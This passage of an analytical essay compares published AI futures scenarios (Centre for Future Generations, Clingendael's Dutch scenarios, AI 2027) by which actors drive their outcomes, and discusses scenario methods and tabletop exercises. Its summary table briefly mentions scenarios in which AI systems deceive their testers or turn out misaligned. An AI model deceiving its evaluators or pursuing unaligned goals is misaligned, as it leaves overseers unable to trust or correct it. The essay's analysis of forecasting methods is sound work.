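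Arms Race depends on two leaders. As in *AI 2027*, about 200 people know of a secret American project, and China steals its models. In July 2028 China's president proposes a pause in military AI, linked to Chinese action over Taiwan, and Washington refuses because nobody could verify it. In one ending, China's president invades Taiwan a month later, and largely automated armies fight a war that moves too fast for human commanders. In the other, he imposes a blockade and makes a nuclear threat, and the American president offers concessions. The EU and several neutral countries then send auditors to data centres and chip factories.

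Those auditors supply part of what Washington said was missing in July. They can't rule out hidden data centres, but they make a truce workable. The scenario doesn't include a version in which the allies have the auditors ready before China makes its offer. That version would test allied power better than any summit demanding a pause.

Two of the five splits, in Big AI and Arms Race, therefore depend mainly on what governments decide, while the other three depend more on whether a technical effort succeeds. The scenarios also assume different rates of progress from the start, so comparing their endings can't isolate the effect of any institution. According to the Centre for Future Generations' notes on method, the compute used in the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off.

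### Three Dutch futures

*From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (2025) contains three scenarios that Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues at Clingendael, an institute for international relations in The Hague, wrote for the Dutch intelligence service and the country's digital infrastructure authority. The scenarios leave out AGI, so they can't test the ending of *AI 2027*, but they give European institutions decisions to make about less powerful AI.

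In the first scenario, anyone can download capable AI. Unknown attackers use a drone swarm to hit five container ships in Rotterdam. Meta could help the authorities trace fake videos before the 2029 European elections, but it cooperates only when it chooses. Denmark's parliament prepares to vote on mass surveillance.

In the second scenario, AI agents are everywhere and the balance of power keeps shifting. The Dutch government blocks Alphabet's hostile bid for rAIdar, a fictional Dutch company whose radar software has military uses. Then the United Arab Emirates unveils a cheap weapon against missiles, China copies it for Russia, and Western air defences look outdated within weeks. Protecting one company does little to secure a country's position when a breakthrough elsewhere can upset it.

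The third begins when President Trump demands that the EU choose between American and Chinese technology and drop most of its AI rules. The EU complies, and by 2029 it depends on American systems that it can't control. Russia makes the same mistake with Chinese systems, and China paralyses parts of the Russian power grid when several regions resist its orders.

Gomes and colleagues rate the third future as the most harmful, with a high impact on all six of the Netherlands' national security interests. The first has a medium impact on five of them and a low impact on the sixth. The researchers had sorted possible futures by whether Europeans have access to the latest AI and how widespread AI becomes. The third future assumes that Europe has no advanced AI of its own, and they use the ultimatum to explain how that happened. The ratings therefore don't show that the EU's surrender causes the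 extra harm.

They also wrote up the three futures that differ most from the present and left out a fourth that resembles it. This is sensible for a security service, which needs to prepare for surprises, but it makes dramatic decisions look more common than they are likely to be.

| Scenario | Written by | Who decides something | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Optimistic" timeline | A LessWrong contributor | US president, investors, China's leaders, TSMC's engineers | The loss of Taiwan's chips, and how useful extra copies of an AI are |
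| Plateau | Centre for Future Generations | Investors; later the US, EU and China | Whether one huge training run works |
| Big AI | Centre for Future Generations | Investors, White House, European Commission | The reach of a US order, and whether Europe has its own AI |
| Diplomacy | Centre for Future Generations | Testing institutes, US and Chinese leaders | Whether researchers can detect deception |
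| Arms Race | Centre for Future Generations | US and Chinese leaders; later the EU and neutral states | Invasion or blockade of Taiwan |
| Take-off | Centre for Future Generations | AI companies, US president | Whether the AI systems are aligned |
| Port of Rotterdam | Gomes and colleagues | Meta, Danish parliament | Who misuses open models |
| Fragile power balance | Gomes and colleagues | Dutch government, US administration, Gulf states | Who makes the next breakthrough |
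| White flag | Gomes and colleagues | President Trump, EU, Beijing | Europe's dependence on foreign AI |

No court, insurer or American state legislature changes the course of any of these nine scenarios. The second Dutch future mentions American judges only because the administration has replaced some of them with AI. Writers who set out to correct *AI 2027* have mostly given decisions to investors, chip makers and European governments.

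The writers' purposes help explain which actors they chose. The LessWrong contributor wanted to show that catastrophe isn't inevitable and needed something to stop the chips. Gomes and colleagues were advising Dutch agencies. *Europe 2031* gives European leaders the main parts because its authors want them to act, the Citrini scenario focuses on the lenders its investor readers watch, and *AI 2040* relies on the president its authors hope to persuade. An actor's importance in a scenario is therefore weak evidence of its importance in the world.

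### Choosing a cast by method

A formal method can make these choices easier to check. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine, each framed as a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI can make AI research three times as fast, and another is whether at least 20 countries have signed a binding agreement. The nine questions give 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

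To keep the nine factors independent of one another, the team left out underlying causes such as public backlash, a global economic crisis, chip supply and a Chinese move against Taiwan. Voters, lenders and chip makers would have their effect through these causes. No factor on the published list covers what a court, a legislature or an insurer does. The grid can record that a treaty exists, but not which parliament nearly stopped it. Some of the excluded causes still appear in the written scenarios. Taiwan is central to Arms Race, and Plateau includes a recession.

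The political scientist Amos Perlmutter and the game theorist Reinhard Selten developed Scenario Bundle Analysis for international crises. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) sets out a more formal version meant for software. Before anyone writes a story, experts list the actors and possible coalitions, and what each wants, fears and can do. Analysts then draw a tree of possible moves and work backwards from the final choices, asking at each point which option the actor would prefer.

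The transfer of compute in *AI 2027* shows the difference this could make. Suppose the experts add a judge to the list and expect her to block the transfer. OpenBrain's rivals would then rather sue than accept a token payment, and the White House, expecting a lawsuit, would rather offer them a fair price or ask Congress for a new law. The judge would change the deal without hearing a case, so a writer who asks only what happens next could easily miss her.

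Pitz and Ferraz distinguish this "most rational path" from the "most likely path", which analysts find by comparing likelihoods. *AI 2027* is closer to the second kind, since it tries to describe the most likely course of events.

Adding actors to a scenario makes it less likely to be right throughout. Twelve actors, about as many as in the table of *AI 2027*'s cast, produce 4,096 possible stories if each makes one yes-or-no choice. If a writer has an 80% chance of guessing each choice correctly, a story with four actors has a 41% chance of being right throughout, and one with twelve has a 7% chance. A longer cast is therefore better for finding out what could go differently than for predicting what will happen.

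Outside reviewers can also lead a team to add missing actors. The Centre for Future Generations first assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers argued that states might settle into a long, guarded rivalry, and the team added that as a second ending. The scenario includes a truce and its auditors partly because of the reviewers' argument.

The 20 reviewers came from universities, civil society and government. They included Kokotajlo and Lifland, so similarities between these scenarios and *AI 2027* are not independent confirmation. The team kept out people with direct ties to industry, which protected it from commercial pressure but also excluded anyone with inside knowledge of how a chip maker, lender or insurer makes decisions. Clingendael, by contrast, invited people from the AI sector to its workshop.

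### Testing one actor at a time

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole field for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found that the field has no settled forecasts for checking forecasters' accuracy and too little independent testing of its influential models. They want economists and historians of technology to challenge assumptions shared by today's small group of forecasters. Their review has limits too. AI models wrote most of the prose, which the researchers then checked, and Kokotajlo is among the people thanked for comments.

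In their review, Sarma and colleagues mostly assume that investment and progress will continue. They name tighter credit, compute shortages, public backlash and regulation as possible causes of another AI winter, but they don't develop that scenario. They therefore set aside several of the actors that *AI 2027* leaves out.

Their most useful proposal here is to make forecasts conditional on decisions. A government that reads that some event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether its own actions would change that chance. For *AI 2027*, a forecaster could estimate the date of superintelligence twice, once with and once without a law that lets auditors inspect models used only inside a company. The difference between the two dates would be the forecaster's estimate of the law's effect on timing.

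Groups of people could explore the same question in tabletop exercises, where each player chooses the moves of a government, company or other institution and an organiser decides what follows. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 such exercises. That number alone doesn't show how often anyone played Congress, an ally or the markets, or whether those players changed a result.

Exercises also tend to make slow or divided institutions act faster and with more unity than they would in reality. One person playing Congress can pass a law in a minute without anyone else's agreement, so the exercise removes the delay and division that *AI 2027* gives as reasons for leaving Congress out. An organiser could restore the delay by leaving the bill's passage to chance, for example by giving it an 11% chance of passing in each month of the game.

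Organisers could then run the exercise many times, with and without a player for Congress, and keep everything else the same. This would isolate the effect of a single actor, at least as the players imagine it, which none of the published scenarios does. If adding Congress raised the share of good endings from 20% to 40%, organisers would need about 80 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
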